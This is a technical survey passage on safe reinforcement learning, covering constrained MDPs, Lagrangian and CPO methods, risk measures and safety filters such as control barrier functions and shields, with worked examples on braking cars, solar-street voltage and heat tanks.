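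### Trust and justified trust

Trust is a willingness to rely on something, and it is justified only if that thing is reliable. Much of the literature nonetheless treats higher trust as a success. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and suggests testing this by making the system less trustworthy and seeing whether people's trust falls.

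By that standard, the coffee experiment is largely inconclusive. Every robot participants saw had failed, because Singh and colleagues deliberately trained policies that would break when the kitchen changed. Participants who received explanations understood these failures better, yet reported more trust. That could be reasonable, since someone who knows that a robot fails only when an object has moved can rely on it in an undisturbed kitchen. But they may also have trusted the system more because they liked the helpful pictures that came with it. Either reason would produce the same answers on the questionnaire.

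The studies lack a test in which people who must decide when to take over supervise both a reliable policy and an unreliable one, each with and without explanations. If explanations produced justified trust, people would intervene less often with the reliable policy and more often with the unreliable one. If explanations reduced interventions for both, they would make people more likely to accept a dangerous controller.

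## Theory: keeping expected harm below a limit

Much of the theory of safe RL is an attempt to prove that a learned controller is reliable. The standard approach is to score harm separately from reward and limit the average harm the policy may cause.

### A limit in place of a penalty

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with two additions: a cost function, which gives each step a number for the harm done, and a limit d. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem as follows, where π is the policy, r the reward and c the cost at each step t:

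maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

E is the average over all random outcomes that could occur while the policy controls the system. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

The street with rooftop solar panels gives an example, again with invented numbers and, for simplicity, no discounting. For ten steps around noon, the voltage is 1.06 unless the controller absorbs 0.1 units of reactive power, which brings it down to the limit of 1.05. Each correction earns a reward of −0.1, and each step above 1.05 has a cost of 1. The utility tolerates two such steps a day on average, so d = 2. If the policy's only input is the voltage, it cannot distinguish the ten steps, and the best permitted policy leaves the overvoltage uncorrected with probability 0.2 at each step. Its return is −0.8 a day on average, compared with −1.0 for correcting every time.

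No fixed penalty makes this policy score higher than all others. Suppose the reward subtracts λ for each violation. With λ below 0.1, the optimal policy never corrects and causes ten violations a day. With λ above 0.1, it always corrects and causes none. At exactly 0.1, every policy scores the same. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that optimal policies for a CMDP may have to choose actions at random to meet the limits exactly. To avoid randomness, an engineer could add a clock to the controller's inputs so that it skips the same two corrections every day.

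Behavior can also depend sharply on the penalty coefficient in larger problems. Achiam and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost to leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot accumulated very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei add in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Even if a penalty produces a safe final policy, it does not ensure that policies earlier in training stay within the limit.

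Ray and colleagues also address the objection that a constraint only moves the problem, because somebody still has to write the cost function and may get it wrong. They reply that a cost such as "do not physically strike a human" can be reused across tasks, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the cost separate from the reward, but it doesn't help with a hazard that nobody thought to include in the cost.

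### Adjusting the price of a violation

For a small system with a known model, a computer can solve the CMDP exactly by linear programming. Its unknowns are the discounted shares of time spent in each state taking each action, and both the return and the cost are weighted sums of these shares. Neural-network policies are far too large for this, so researchers mostly use the *Lagrangian method*, which searches for the right penalty during training. It combines the two scores into one:

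L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. Training repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the policy a little towards a higher value of J − λJ_C, with λ held fixed.
2. Run the new policy and estimate its average cost.
3. Replace λ by λ + K(J_C − d), or by zero if the result is negative. K sets how fast the price moves.

In the street example, the correct value of λ is 0.1. Let p be the probability that the policy ignores an overvoltage. Suppose p starts at 0.5, λ starts at zero, and the step size K for λ is 0.02. Each policy update adds 0.2 × (1 − 10λ) to p, keeping it between 0 and 1. The expected number of violations per day is then 7, 7, 5 and 1.8 after the first four rounds. It stays at zero for the next four rounds, climbs back to 4.0 by the thirteenth, and starts to fall again. The number swings because λ keeps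 growing while it exceeds the limit. By the time it is back at the limit, λ has reached 0.26, so the policy overcorrects.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar fault in control engineering. The multiplier adds up past errors, which is what the integral term of a PID controller does, and a badly tuned integral term on its own oscillates. They therefore supplied the other two terms:

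λ = K_P × (J_C − d) + K_I × (running sum of J_C − d) + K_D × (rise in cost since the last round)

Neither the running sum nor λ can fall below zero, and the last term is zero when the cost has fallen. With K_P = 0.04, K_I = 0.02 and K_D = 0, the street's violations go from 7 to 3, 1.8, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9, approaching 2.

In their experiments, simulated robots searched an arena for goals while avoiding hazards. The plain Lagrangian method overshot the limit or oscillated in most of these tasks. A larger K_I removed the oscillation but lowered the return, because the multiplier swung between extremes. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations over a wide range of settings and kept returns high, and the derivative term prevented overshoot in the cases shown. The method remains sensitive to units. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises the right multiplier tenfold, so Stooke and colleagues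 added a step that rescales the reward and harm scores against each other.

Some of these training runs lasted 40 million steps. A run that long on the real plant would take about 228 years at the heating network's 480 decisions a day.

### Limiting each update

Lagrangian methods let the policy break the limit on the way to a solution. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep the intermediate policies close to the limit as well. An update has up to five steps:

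1. The program runs the current policy and estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the return and the cost.
2. It restricts its search to policies close to the current one. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they differ. Its average over the states may not exceed δ.
3. Within this region, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is at most d. It computes a fresh multiplier for this purpose each time.
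4. It checks the result against the sampled data and shortens the step until the estimated cost respects the limit.
5. If no policy in the region meets the limit, it disregards the reward and moves in the direction that lowers the cost.

Because the predictions are only approximate, the new policy can still exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues proved how far:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

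Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before returning to the old policy.

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows an excess of √0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.01² ≈ 140. But if the harm at each step is at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound rules out nothing. To guarantee an excess of at most 1 with the same γ and ε, δ would have to be about 0.0000005, roughly 20,000 times smaller. With γ = 0.9 and the original δ, the allowed excess is only 1.3 out of a possible 10, so the bound can be informative when the controller looks only a few steps ahead.

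CPO can still perform well with a bound this loose, but the proof gives no reason to expect it to. Achiam and colleagues had derived a stricter update with a full guarantee but judged its steps too small to be practical, so they approximated it with CPO. In their tests, CPO held the cost close to the limit. A Lagrangian method with the same update rule usually met the limit in the end but exceeded it earlier in training. In one run, the cost spiked around the 350th update, when the four-legged robot learned to run and the multiplier could not rise fast enough.

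### What an average allows

A limit on average harm can allow rare disasters as well as brief voltage spikes. Suppose a utility permits an average of one minute of overvoltage a day. Over 100 days, a policy causes no overvoltage on 95 days, five minutes on each of four days and 80 minutes on the remaining day. The total is 100 minutes, so the policy meets the limit, but 80 minutes at a high enough voltage could ruin equipment.

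*Saute RL* (2022) compared several methods on a simulated car that had to reach a goal, and measured the safety cost of its runs during training. Without any constraint, the average cost was 19.9, and 1% of runs exceeded 68. The PID Lagrangian method reduced the average to 13.7, but 1% of its runs exceeded 83. Comparing only the averages would therefore make the PID Lagrangian policy look safer, even though its worst runs had higher costs.

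Discounting creates another gap because it gives less weight to future harm, just as it does to future savings in the heating network. But a transformer burning out tomorrow is as serious as one burning out today. Researchers can avoid this by limiting the undiscounted total harm over a fixed period, as Stooke and colleagues did.

The sim-to-real gap affects expected harm as well as rewards, so a policy can stay within its harm limit in training but exceed it on the real equipment, and refining the multiplier won't prevent this.

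Violations during training harm nobody if the training takes place in a simulator. Ray and colleagues expected that simulators would prove inadequate for complex systems and for work alongside people, so training would move to the real world and safe exploration would become essential. Grid researchers still train in simulators. For a utility that installs a finished policy, the tail of the cost distribution after training matters more than a smooth training curve.

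### Stricter limits

Researchers can constrain more than the average in several ways, and the hundred days of overvoltage show how these differ. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a bad outcome, for example by allowing ten minutes or more of overvoltage on at most 1% of days. The policy meets this limit because only one of the hundred days was that bad. It would still do so if that day had brought 800 minutes of overvoltage, because the constraint limits only how often bad days occur.

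*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) does measure this. It is the average cost over the worst x% of outcomes, for a chosen x. The worst 5% of the hundred days are the four five-minute days and the 80-minute day, so the CVaR at 5% is 20 minutes. A utility that capped CVaR at ten minutes would reject the policy.

An *almost-sure* constraint requires the total to stay within the limit with probability 1, in every run that could occur. The strictest version, which fits a voltage band, applies to each step separately.

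*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, shows how some of these forms relate. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is hard to constrain directly, but it cannot exceed the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. A policy that averages 0.001 such steps per year therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of any violation that year. This guarantee requires that later steps are not discounted. The drawback is excessive caution, because if violations typically last 20 steps, the policy has to be about 20 times safer than a direct limit on the probability would require.

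The survey also records which methods come with a proof of safety. For the average-cost problem, it lists 18 methods that learn by interacting with the system. One has a guarantee that covers training, five have a guarantee that applies after training has converged, and the other twelve, including CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, have neither. Achiam and colleagues claim that CPO nearly satisfies the limit at every update, but their guarantee allows an excess of 140 on a scale that ends at 100, so the survey's classification is reasonable. For the strictest problem, which sets a fixed limit at every step, seven of eight methods have a guarantee during training, several of them because they correct actions before the equipment carries them out.

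*Saute RL* aims to keep the total cost below a limit almost surely, meaning with probability 1, and Wachi and colleagues list its guarantee as one that holds after convergence. On the car task, its average cost during training was 0.22, and at least 99% of its runs had no cost at all, so the remaining runs, at most 1%, must have had an average cost of at least 22. These figures are far better than those of the other methods, but they also show that the policy is not almost surely safe while it is still learning.

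### How often the methods break their limits

Before 2019, each team tested its method on its own tasks, which made comparison difficult. In November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of 18 simulated benchmark tasks for robots that have to avoid hazards while they learn. The layout changes at random in every run so that a policy cannot memorise a route. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting three results: the final policy's performance, whether that policy stays within the limit, and the average harm over the whole of training.

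In their first comparison, CPO did worse than the Lagrangian methods, reversing the earlier ranking. A plausible explanation is that results on a few tasks are a poor guide to how a method will do on others. Rivalry between teams is a less likely explanation, since Achiam worked on both papers.

*GUARD* (2023) extends Safety Gym. Recent comparisons use Safety-Gymnasium, a successor from the same year. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) used four Safety-Gymnasium tasks in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, in which different kinds of robots have to reach goals. They trained each method five times and recorded the share of runs that violated the constraint during the last tenth of training. The table compares their method, CCPO, with three others. PPO-Lag adds a Lagrangian multiplier to PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, and FRI learns which states a policy can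 remain safe from.

| Method | Point robot | Car | Four-legged robot | Racecar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 50.2% | 46.9% | 4.8% | 26.1% |
| PPO-Lag | 46.5% | 48.5% | 3.3% | 17.6% |
| FRI | 4.8% | 6.6% | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| CCPO | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

On two of the four tasks, the classic methods violated the constraint in about half of all runs. This may be how the methods are designed to behave. Hao and colleagues do not state how much cost makes a run count as a violation. If the threshold is the limit itself, a policy whose average cost equals the limit, with runs spread evenly on either side, will exceed it in half of its runs. CPO tends to push the cost up to the limit because staying below it gives up reward. The 50% violation rate would then result from limiting the average cost, when an operator probably wanted a limit on each run.

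CCPO's violation rates are much lower, but its developers ran the comparison themselves, including the competing methods. Low violation rates can also come with lower returns. On the racecar task, CCPO's return was 13.9, compared with 17.7 for CPO and 25.9 for FRI, which violated the constraint in more than four out of five runs. Even the better violation rates are high for physical equipment. If each run represented a day of operation, a 4.9% rate would mean about 18 days with a violation each year, and a 0.3% rate would mean one about every eleven months.

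Hao and colleagues also tested emergency braking, where a car has to stop before an obstacle and the optimal solution is known. CPO stopped in time from all 15 starting positions, but its total penalty for braking effort and speed was on average 39% above the optimum. PPO-Lag failed to stop in time from at least one position. CCPO stopped in time from all 15, with a penalty about 1% above the optimum. The same constraint may therefore reduce performance a lot under one algorithm and very little under another, which bears on the argument that safety measures cancel out the benefit of RL. However, the simulated car has only two state variables, and its equations of motion leave out the road surface.

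### Guarantees over a finite number of updates

Hao and colleagues prove results about each update and about a finite number of updates, whereas many older proofs concern the policy that training would reach if it went on forever. Their method computes two directions in which to change the policy's parameters, one that raises the return fastest and one that lowers the risk fastest, and handles cases where they conflict.

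Suppose a policy has two parameters, the return rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), and the risk falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1). Adding the two gives (0, 1), which lowers the risk but leaves the return unchanged. CCPO first removes the part of each direction that opposes the other, leaving (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). It then takes a weighted sum, about (0.29, 0.71), which points partly along both original directions, so a small enough step raises the return and lowers the risk. A second theorem states that after a finite number of updates the risk comes within a chosen tolerance of the lowest achievable value and stays there.

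Both theorems assume that the program knows the two directions exactly, but in practice it estimates them from samples. The second also assumes that the risk direction never fades while the risk is above its minimum. Hao and colleagues cite a proof of a similar property for policies stored as finite tables, but not for neural networks. The proven maximum number of updates can also be very large. The permitted step size shrinks with the square of the tolerance, so once the tolerance is small, halving it raises that maximum at least eightfold.

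The lowest achievable risk may also be higher than the utility's chosen limit. If even the safest policy the neural network can represent violates the voltage band every week, training that gets close to that policy still satisfies the theorem.

The measure of risk is also discounted. In its simplest form, where a state is either safe or unsafe, the risk is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. For γ = 0.99 and 480 decisions a day, a controller that first breaks the limit after exactly one day has a risk of 0.008. It would therefore meet a tolerance of 0.01, as would a controller that never breaks the limit.

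## Theory: correcting unsafe actions before they are carried out

A policy that keeps average harm below a limit can still choose a disastrous action. A safety filter guards against this by checking each action the policy proposes before the equipment carries it out. The filter then passes the action on unchanged, alters it or replaces it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in machines that act on the physical world, describes such a filter as combining a monitor that evaluates proposed actions with a mechanism that intervenes.

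On the street with solar panels, the filter only had to keep the inverter's reactive power within a fixed range, because the voltage at each moment depended only on the present action. In most machines, earlier actions also have lasting effects, such as speed or stored heat. An action that breaks no limit now can therefore lead to a state where disaster is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. For example, a car moving towards a wall at 20 m/s from one metre away has not yet hit it, but no action can prevent the collision.

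### States from which safety can be maintained

A filter therefore needs to know which states are recoverable as well as which are harmless. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition that covers most methods. A function φ(s, a) equals 1 if the filter has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. An action passes only if every state it could lead to meets the safety requirements and itself has at least one verified action. The safe set consists of all states with a verified action:

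safe set = {s : φ(s, a) = 1 for at least one a}

If the system starts in this set and carries out only verified actions, it never leaves, because each verified action leads to another state in the set, where another verified action is available. Engineers call such a set control invariant.

The function φ may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. It can therefore use simplified calculations, as long as their errors only lead it to reject safe actions.

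A car approaching a stopped car illustrates most of the methods. The moving car is 40 m away, travels at v = 20 m/s and can brake at up to 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2 × 6), or 33.3 m. The safe set contains every combination of gap and speed in which the gap is at least the stopping distance, so the car is still inside it.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h measures how far the system is from the edge of the safe set. It is positive inside, zero at the edge and negative outside. For the car, h is the gap minus the stopping distance, 6.7 m. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the underlying mathematics to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a system stays inside a set if h never decreases at the edge. The modern version applies everywhere in the set:

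dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = h, with a rate constant of 1 per second. h can fall quickly when the system is far from the edge, but only slowly near the edge, and it cannot fall at the edge itself.

If the car brakes at b m/s², the gap shrinks at a rate of v and the stopping distance shrinks at vb/6, so dh/dt = −v + vb/6. If the policy proposes to hold speed, b = 0 and h would fall at 20 m/s, but the condition allows at most 6.7 m/s. Solving −20 + 20b/6 ≥ −6.7 gives b ≥ 4. The filter therefore replaces the proposal with braking at 4 m/s². It would leave any proposed braking between 4 and 6 m/s² unchanged.

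The general rule is b ≥ 6(1 − h/v). As h approaches zero, the required braking rises towards 6 m/s² but never exceeds it, so the brakes can always deliver what the filter requires. This definition of h treats a gap of zero as safe, so a real design would subtract a margin.

When there are several controls, such as steering and braking, the filter looks for the smallest change that satisfies the condition:

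minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

For systems whose equations are linear in the control u, this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

Finding h is the hard part. The gap alone would not work, because its rate of change is −v however hard the car brakes at that moment. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) uses the rule that a driver should keep a distance in metres of at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. This rule is plausible, but setting h = gap − 1.8v does not work either. At 20 m/s the rule requires 36 m, so the car obeys it with 4 m to spare. But the barrier condition is then −20 + 1.8b ≥ −4, which requires braking at 8.9 m/s² or more, and the car cannot brake that hard.

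The simulated cruise controller in that paper had a similar conflict. It kept its distance behind a slower vehicle but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration, because nothing restricted the force at the wheels. To fix this, the paper derives two barriers that account for the braking limit. One is simple but has a smaller safe set, and the other is more complicated but has the largest possible safe set when rolling resistance is ignored. The paper's lane-keeping barrier has the same form as the braking example. It is the distance left to the edge of the lane minus the distance needed to stop the sideways drift.

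Ames and colleagues describe a more general method. An engineer picks a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines h as the smallest safety margin that would occur if the manoeuvre began now. For the car, h is the gap minus the stopping distance. In more complex systems there may be no formula for the smallest margin, so the filter has to compute the margin and its sensitivity to every state variable by simulation.

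### Lyapunov functions

Control engineers have long used Lyapunov functions to prove that a system is stable, meaning that it settles at a target. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and the controller has to keep reducing it. For the proportional controller on the solar street, with a gain of 5, V could be the squared distance between the voltage and 1.04, where the voltage settles. V then falls to a quarter of its value at each step. With a gain of 20, the balance point is 1.02 and the voltage's distance from it doubles at each step, so V quadruples and no longer meets the requirement that it keep decreasing.

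A controller can be stable but unsafe, for example if it settles at a voltage of 1.06 when the allowed band ends at 1.05. A Lyapunov function V can still define a safe set, because a system whose V never rises cannot leave the region where V is below a given value. Ames and colleagues consider this condition too restrictive, because it also prevents the system from leaving any smaller region of this kind that it enters. A voltage that had reached 1.041 could not return to 1.045, although both are within the band.

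Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, trace the use of these functions in RL back to Perkins and Barto in 2002. Perkins and Barto used Lyapunov functions to design several controllers so that any sequence of switches between them was safe, and let an RL program learn only when to switch. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues gave the learner more freedom. Their method estimates the region from which the system is sure to return to its target and uses new data to update a model of the system. It must start from a policy already known to be safe.

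In more recent methods, a neural network represents the Lyapunov function V, and training penalises violations of the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states. Even if the network satisfies the conditions at every sampled state, it may violate them between samples, and ruling that out requires formal verification. Kushwaha and Biron list the validity of learned Lyapunov functions, especially under distribution shift, as an open problem.

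### Reachability under the worst disturbance

So far the car's brakes have always delivered exactly 6 m/s². Hamilton-Jacobi reachability drops this assumption and treats control as a game against a disturbance that stays within known bounds but always does its worst. For every state it computes the margin that would remain if the controller made the best possible moves and the disturbance the worst:

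M(s) = the highest value the controller can guarantee for the smallest future gap

The safe set consists of all states where M is at least zero. If full braking slows the car by 5 to 6 m/s², depending on the road, the worst-case stopping distance at 20 m/s is 400/10 = 40 m. M is then zero, and the filter has to brake fully at once, although on a road that allows 6 m/s² the car would stop with 6.7 m to spare.

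*Physical AI* describes a version of this filter that accepts every proposed action inside the set, where M is positive, and hands over to a safety controller at the edge. There, the filter could choose the safe action closest to the proposed one, or the action that moves the system away from danger fastest. Krasowski and colleagues cite Fisac and colleagues' argument that the second option performs better in uncertain real-world conditions.

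The main obstacle is computing M. A table with 100 values per variable needs 10,000 entries for gap and speed, 100 million for four variables and a trillion for six. Krasowski and colleagues cite a practical limit of about four state variables. They also describe set-based reachability, which encloses all possible future states in simple geometric shapes. For most shapes, the computing time grows much more slowly with the number of variables, but the method cannot represent safe sets of arbitrary form.

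### Predictive filters and fallback controllers

A predictive safety filter avoids computing the whole safe set in advance. At each step it looks for a plan of L actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. The plan must break no limits and end in a small set of states known to be safe indefinitely. For the car, that set could be all states in which it is stopped with some gap left. Like model predictive control, the filter carries out only the first action before planning again.

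Suppose the filter acts every quarter of a second. If the car holds its speed for one step, the gap will be 35 m, still more than the 33.3 m it needs to stop, so the filter allows it. Holding speed for another step would leave only 30 m, so the filter requires braking at about 4 m/s² for that step, with full braking planned afterwards. The barrier filter would have started braking at 40 m, so the predictive filter intervenes later but brakes harder.

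If the computer finds no valid plan at some step, the filter can follow the rest of the previous plan, which also ends in the safe final set. Krasowski and colleagues describe this backup for systems without disturbances. Disturbances require a robust version, which for fast systems is often limited to linear models. Moving obstacles are also difficult because the final set may change over time. For example, a stationary car is safe only as long as no other vehicle drives into it.

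*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) notes that earlier demonstrations of safety methods often involved small or nearly linear systems operating well away from their limits. It studies racing because racing cars run close to their physical limits. A filter that enforces only safety limits may let a car weave within its lane forever. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (2024), Milios, Wabersich and colleagues therefore add guarantees that the system converges, and demonstrate them on a driver-assistance task.

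Some filters save computation by checking only one backup manoeuvre. For example, a car may carry out a proposed action if braking fully afterwards would still keep it safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods that rely on a backup controller (Backup CBF, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper) by the set of states in which each one leaves the policy's actions unchanged. A filter with a larger set interferes less.

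The Simplex design applies the same idea to whole controllers. A fallback controller that engineers trust runs beside the learned one, and a switch hands over control before the system leaves the region from which the fallback can recover. The old rule-based controller in Lademann and colleagues' heating network serves as a similar fallback. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the learned controller, but they must design the switch carefully. *Physical AI* lists its requirements as a justified recoverable region, enough lead time for sensing and switching delays, and rules for returning control.

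At 20 m/s, the car travels 6 m during a delay of 0.3 seconds, so the learned controller has to hand over control at a gap of 39.3 m rather than 33.3 m. If it regains control as soon as the gap is large enough again, it may accelerate and trigger the next handover, and the car will lurch as control switches back and forth.

### Shields for rules about sequences

Some safety rules concern the order of events rather than a distance or a voltage. Engineers can write these in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "until" and "always" to ordinary logic. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule against choosing the same action three times in a row. A shield is a safety filter that a program builds automatically from such rules.

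Suppose a heat tank must always hold at least one unit of heat, and a boiler that switches off must stay off for three steps to limit wear. Customers draw up to two units per step, and the level never falls while the boiler is on. The program that builds the shield first marks every state that breaks a rule. It then marks every state in which customer demand could force the system into a marked state whatever the boiler does, and repeats this until it finds no more. Switching the boiler off at level 6 breaks no rule immediately, but three steps of maximum demand would empty the tank. The shield therefore blocks the "off" command below level 7.

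Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed this approach for RL in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). In one version, the policy ranks several actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. In all their experiments, shielded programs did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases they learned better. They observe that the safety rules may be simple even when the learning algorithm is complex, and that the shield does not depend on how that algorithm works. The shielded grid controller of 2026 mentioned earlier relies on the same separation between shield and learning algorithm.

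A shield still needs an approximate model of which actions are dangerous in which states. It also works best with a limited number of states, since Krasowski and colleagues report that the computation needed to build it grows exponentially with that number. A real tank's temperature varies continuously, so designers have to divide the range into levels without including a dangerous temperature in a level treated as safe.

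### When an assumption is false

All these guarantees hold only if the model covers the system's real behaviour, disturbances stay within the assumed bounds, sensing is accurate enough and a safe action is still available. If any of these conditions fails, the filter may calculate a large safety margin even when the car is about to collide.

If the road is wet and the tyres can deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop and cannot avoid an obstacle 40 m away. The barrier filter still calculates a margin of 6.7 m. It commands braking at 4 m/s² and then more, which the tyres cannot provide, and the car hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s. The reachability filter that allowed for braking as weak as 5 m/s² would brake fully from the start, but the car would hit the obstacle at the same speed because braking on this road is weaker than the filter assumed possible.

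A sensor error can cause a crash even on a dry road. If the radar reads 40 m when the true gap is 35 m, full braking would still stop the car in time, but the filter calculates that braking at 4 m/s² is enough for now. If the policy keeps proposing to hold speed and the filter applies only the minimum braking it calculates is necessary, the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the perception system needs verification too. Measurements that are 0.25 seconds old have a similar effect because they also overstate the gap by 5 m.

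Sometimes no safe action exists. If another driver cuts in and stops 25 m ahead, the car may still hit them at 10 m/s even under full braking. Engineers therefore often prove a weaker property called legal safety, which excludes unavoidable accidents caused by others. This is a reasonable standard for assigning blame, but passengers can still be injured in those accidents, and calling a vehicle "provably safe" can easily obscure that risk.

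The filter also protects only against hazards its designers included. Braking at 4 m/s² satisfies the barrier even if a lorry is following too closely.

Several methods make the guarantee less fragile. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, study how much of it remains when the model is somewhat wrong. Ames and colleagues point out that a barrier condition defined outside the safe set also drives the system back after noise has pushed it out. The car in the braking example can't recover this way, because once h is negative the rule requires braking at more than 6 m/s², which is beyond the car's limit. A voltage controller with unused inverter capacity would be better able to recover.

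Another safeguard is to check the model during operation. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer on cruise control in which one monitor checks the actions and a second checks whether the system's recent behaviour still matches the model. On the wet road, the second monitor could detect the weak braking soon after it began. That might be too late to avoid this obstacle, but the car could then slow down before the next one.

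### Masking, projection and replacement

Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods by how they handle an unsafe action. Masking prevents the policy from choosing it. Projection moves it to the nearest safe action, as the barrier filter does. Replacement substitutes a safe action that may be unrelated to the one the policy chose, such as a random safe action or an emergency manoeuvre.

The choice affects which actions the program tries during training. Suppose the policy can hold speed, brake at 4 m/s² or brake at 6 m/s², and chooses among them with the probabilities in the first row. In the example, holding speed fails the barrier check.

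| Method | Hold speed | Brake at 4 | Brake at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Masking | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Projection | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 0% | 55% | 45% |
| Replacement with full braking | 0% | 30% | 70% |

Masking preserves the policy's relative preferences among the safe actions. Projection concentrates the agent's experience at the edge of the safe set, while random replacement spreads it over all the safe actions.

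Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five RL algorithms, trained each configuration ten times and gave all the filters the same safe set. None of the filtered programs broke a safety limit, while the unfiltered ones did during training, even after their performance had levelled off.

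Replacement earned the highest average reward on the drone task and intervened less often than projection. Small rounding errors sometimes left projection's optimiser without a solution. Because projection stops at the edge of the safe set, the set of safe actions at the next step was also often small. Masking was easy to apply when the policy chose from a short list of actions. For continuous actions, the tested version required the safe actions to form a box centred within the full range, which can exclude many safe actions.

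This ranking depends partly on how the program learns from an intervention. If the policy proposes to hold speed and the filter brakes instead, the program can record the resulting reward under "hold speed", under "brake", or under "hold speed" with a penalty. The main comparison used the first option, which worked much worse for projection than for replacement. Adding a penalty gave the best results for both, with a higher average reward than the unfiltered programs earned. A team choosing a filter should therefore also consider the training rule.

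The results of other comparisons also depend on the details. Ceusters and colleagues found that replacement with a fail-safe action worked better than random replacement in managing the combined energy supply of a building or site. Brosowsky and colleagues found that masking learned slightly faster than projection in adaptive cruise control. In a driving study by Wang, masking reached the goal less often than projection, but the masking policy had only three actions to choose from. Krasowski and colleagues argue that their results should carry over to larger systems, because engineers often reduce such systems to simple models with an added disturbance. But they tested only two stabilisation tasks, which is weak evidence for that claim, and they call for harder tests themselves.

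### Caution, scale and reliance on the filter

An engineer can make any filter safe by making it very cautious, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that a vehicle with an overcautious filter might stand at the roadside forever. In the car example, the vehicle needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s on a dry road, but a barrier with a rate constant of 1 starts to intervene at 53.3 m. A constant of 2 reduces this to 43.3 m but requires harsher braking later. If the filter always allowed for ice, with braking of only 2 m/s², the required gap would be 100 m even on dry roads, three times the dry-road stopping distance.

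*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that a safety filter need not reduce performance. It proves that if a filter blocks all unsafe actions and interferes no more than necessary, RL eventually performs as well as it would if the optimisation included the same hard limits. Intuitively, the best safe policy never needs an action that such a filter would block. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, filtered programs had no violations and performed at least as well as the comparison methods.

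The proof answers the objection in principle, but much of the caution comes from uncertainty about the road, and an ideal filter for the worst road is still too cautious for a good one. Engineers can narrow the bounds on road conditions by learning them from data, as Krasowski and colleagues note, but bounds learned only from summer driving would leave out ice. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which presents a filter for racing drivers, describes other ways to reduce interference. A planner can account for the filter's likely interventions, or the filter can adjust the conditions it guards against as predictions of what nearby people will do become more certain.

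Filters can also leave a system stuck. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) reports that the filter can create new, unwanted resting points. If a robot's goal lies directly behind an obstacle, the policy may keep commanding forward motion while the filter keeps cancelling it. Stopping may be harmless for a warehouse robot, but it is dangerous for a car on a motorway. Kushwaha and Biron still list such deadlocks among the open problems of barrier methods.

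Scale is the more serious objection for power grids, which have far more than four state variables. Kushwaha and Biron conclude that both Lyapunov and barrier methods are still hardest to apply to systems with many variables or incomplete measurements. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 works on RL with hard safety guarantees, and all six that dealt with power systems used simulators. Their own method computes safe sets for fairly large systems, but then converts them into a form that requires too much computation as the number of variables grows.

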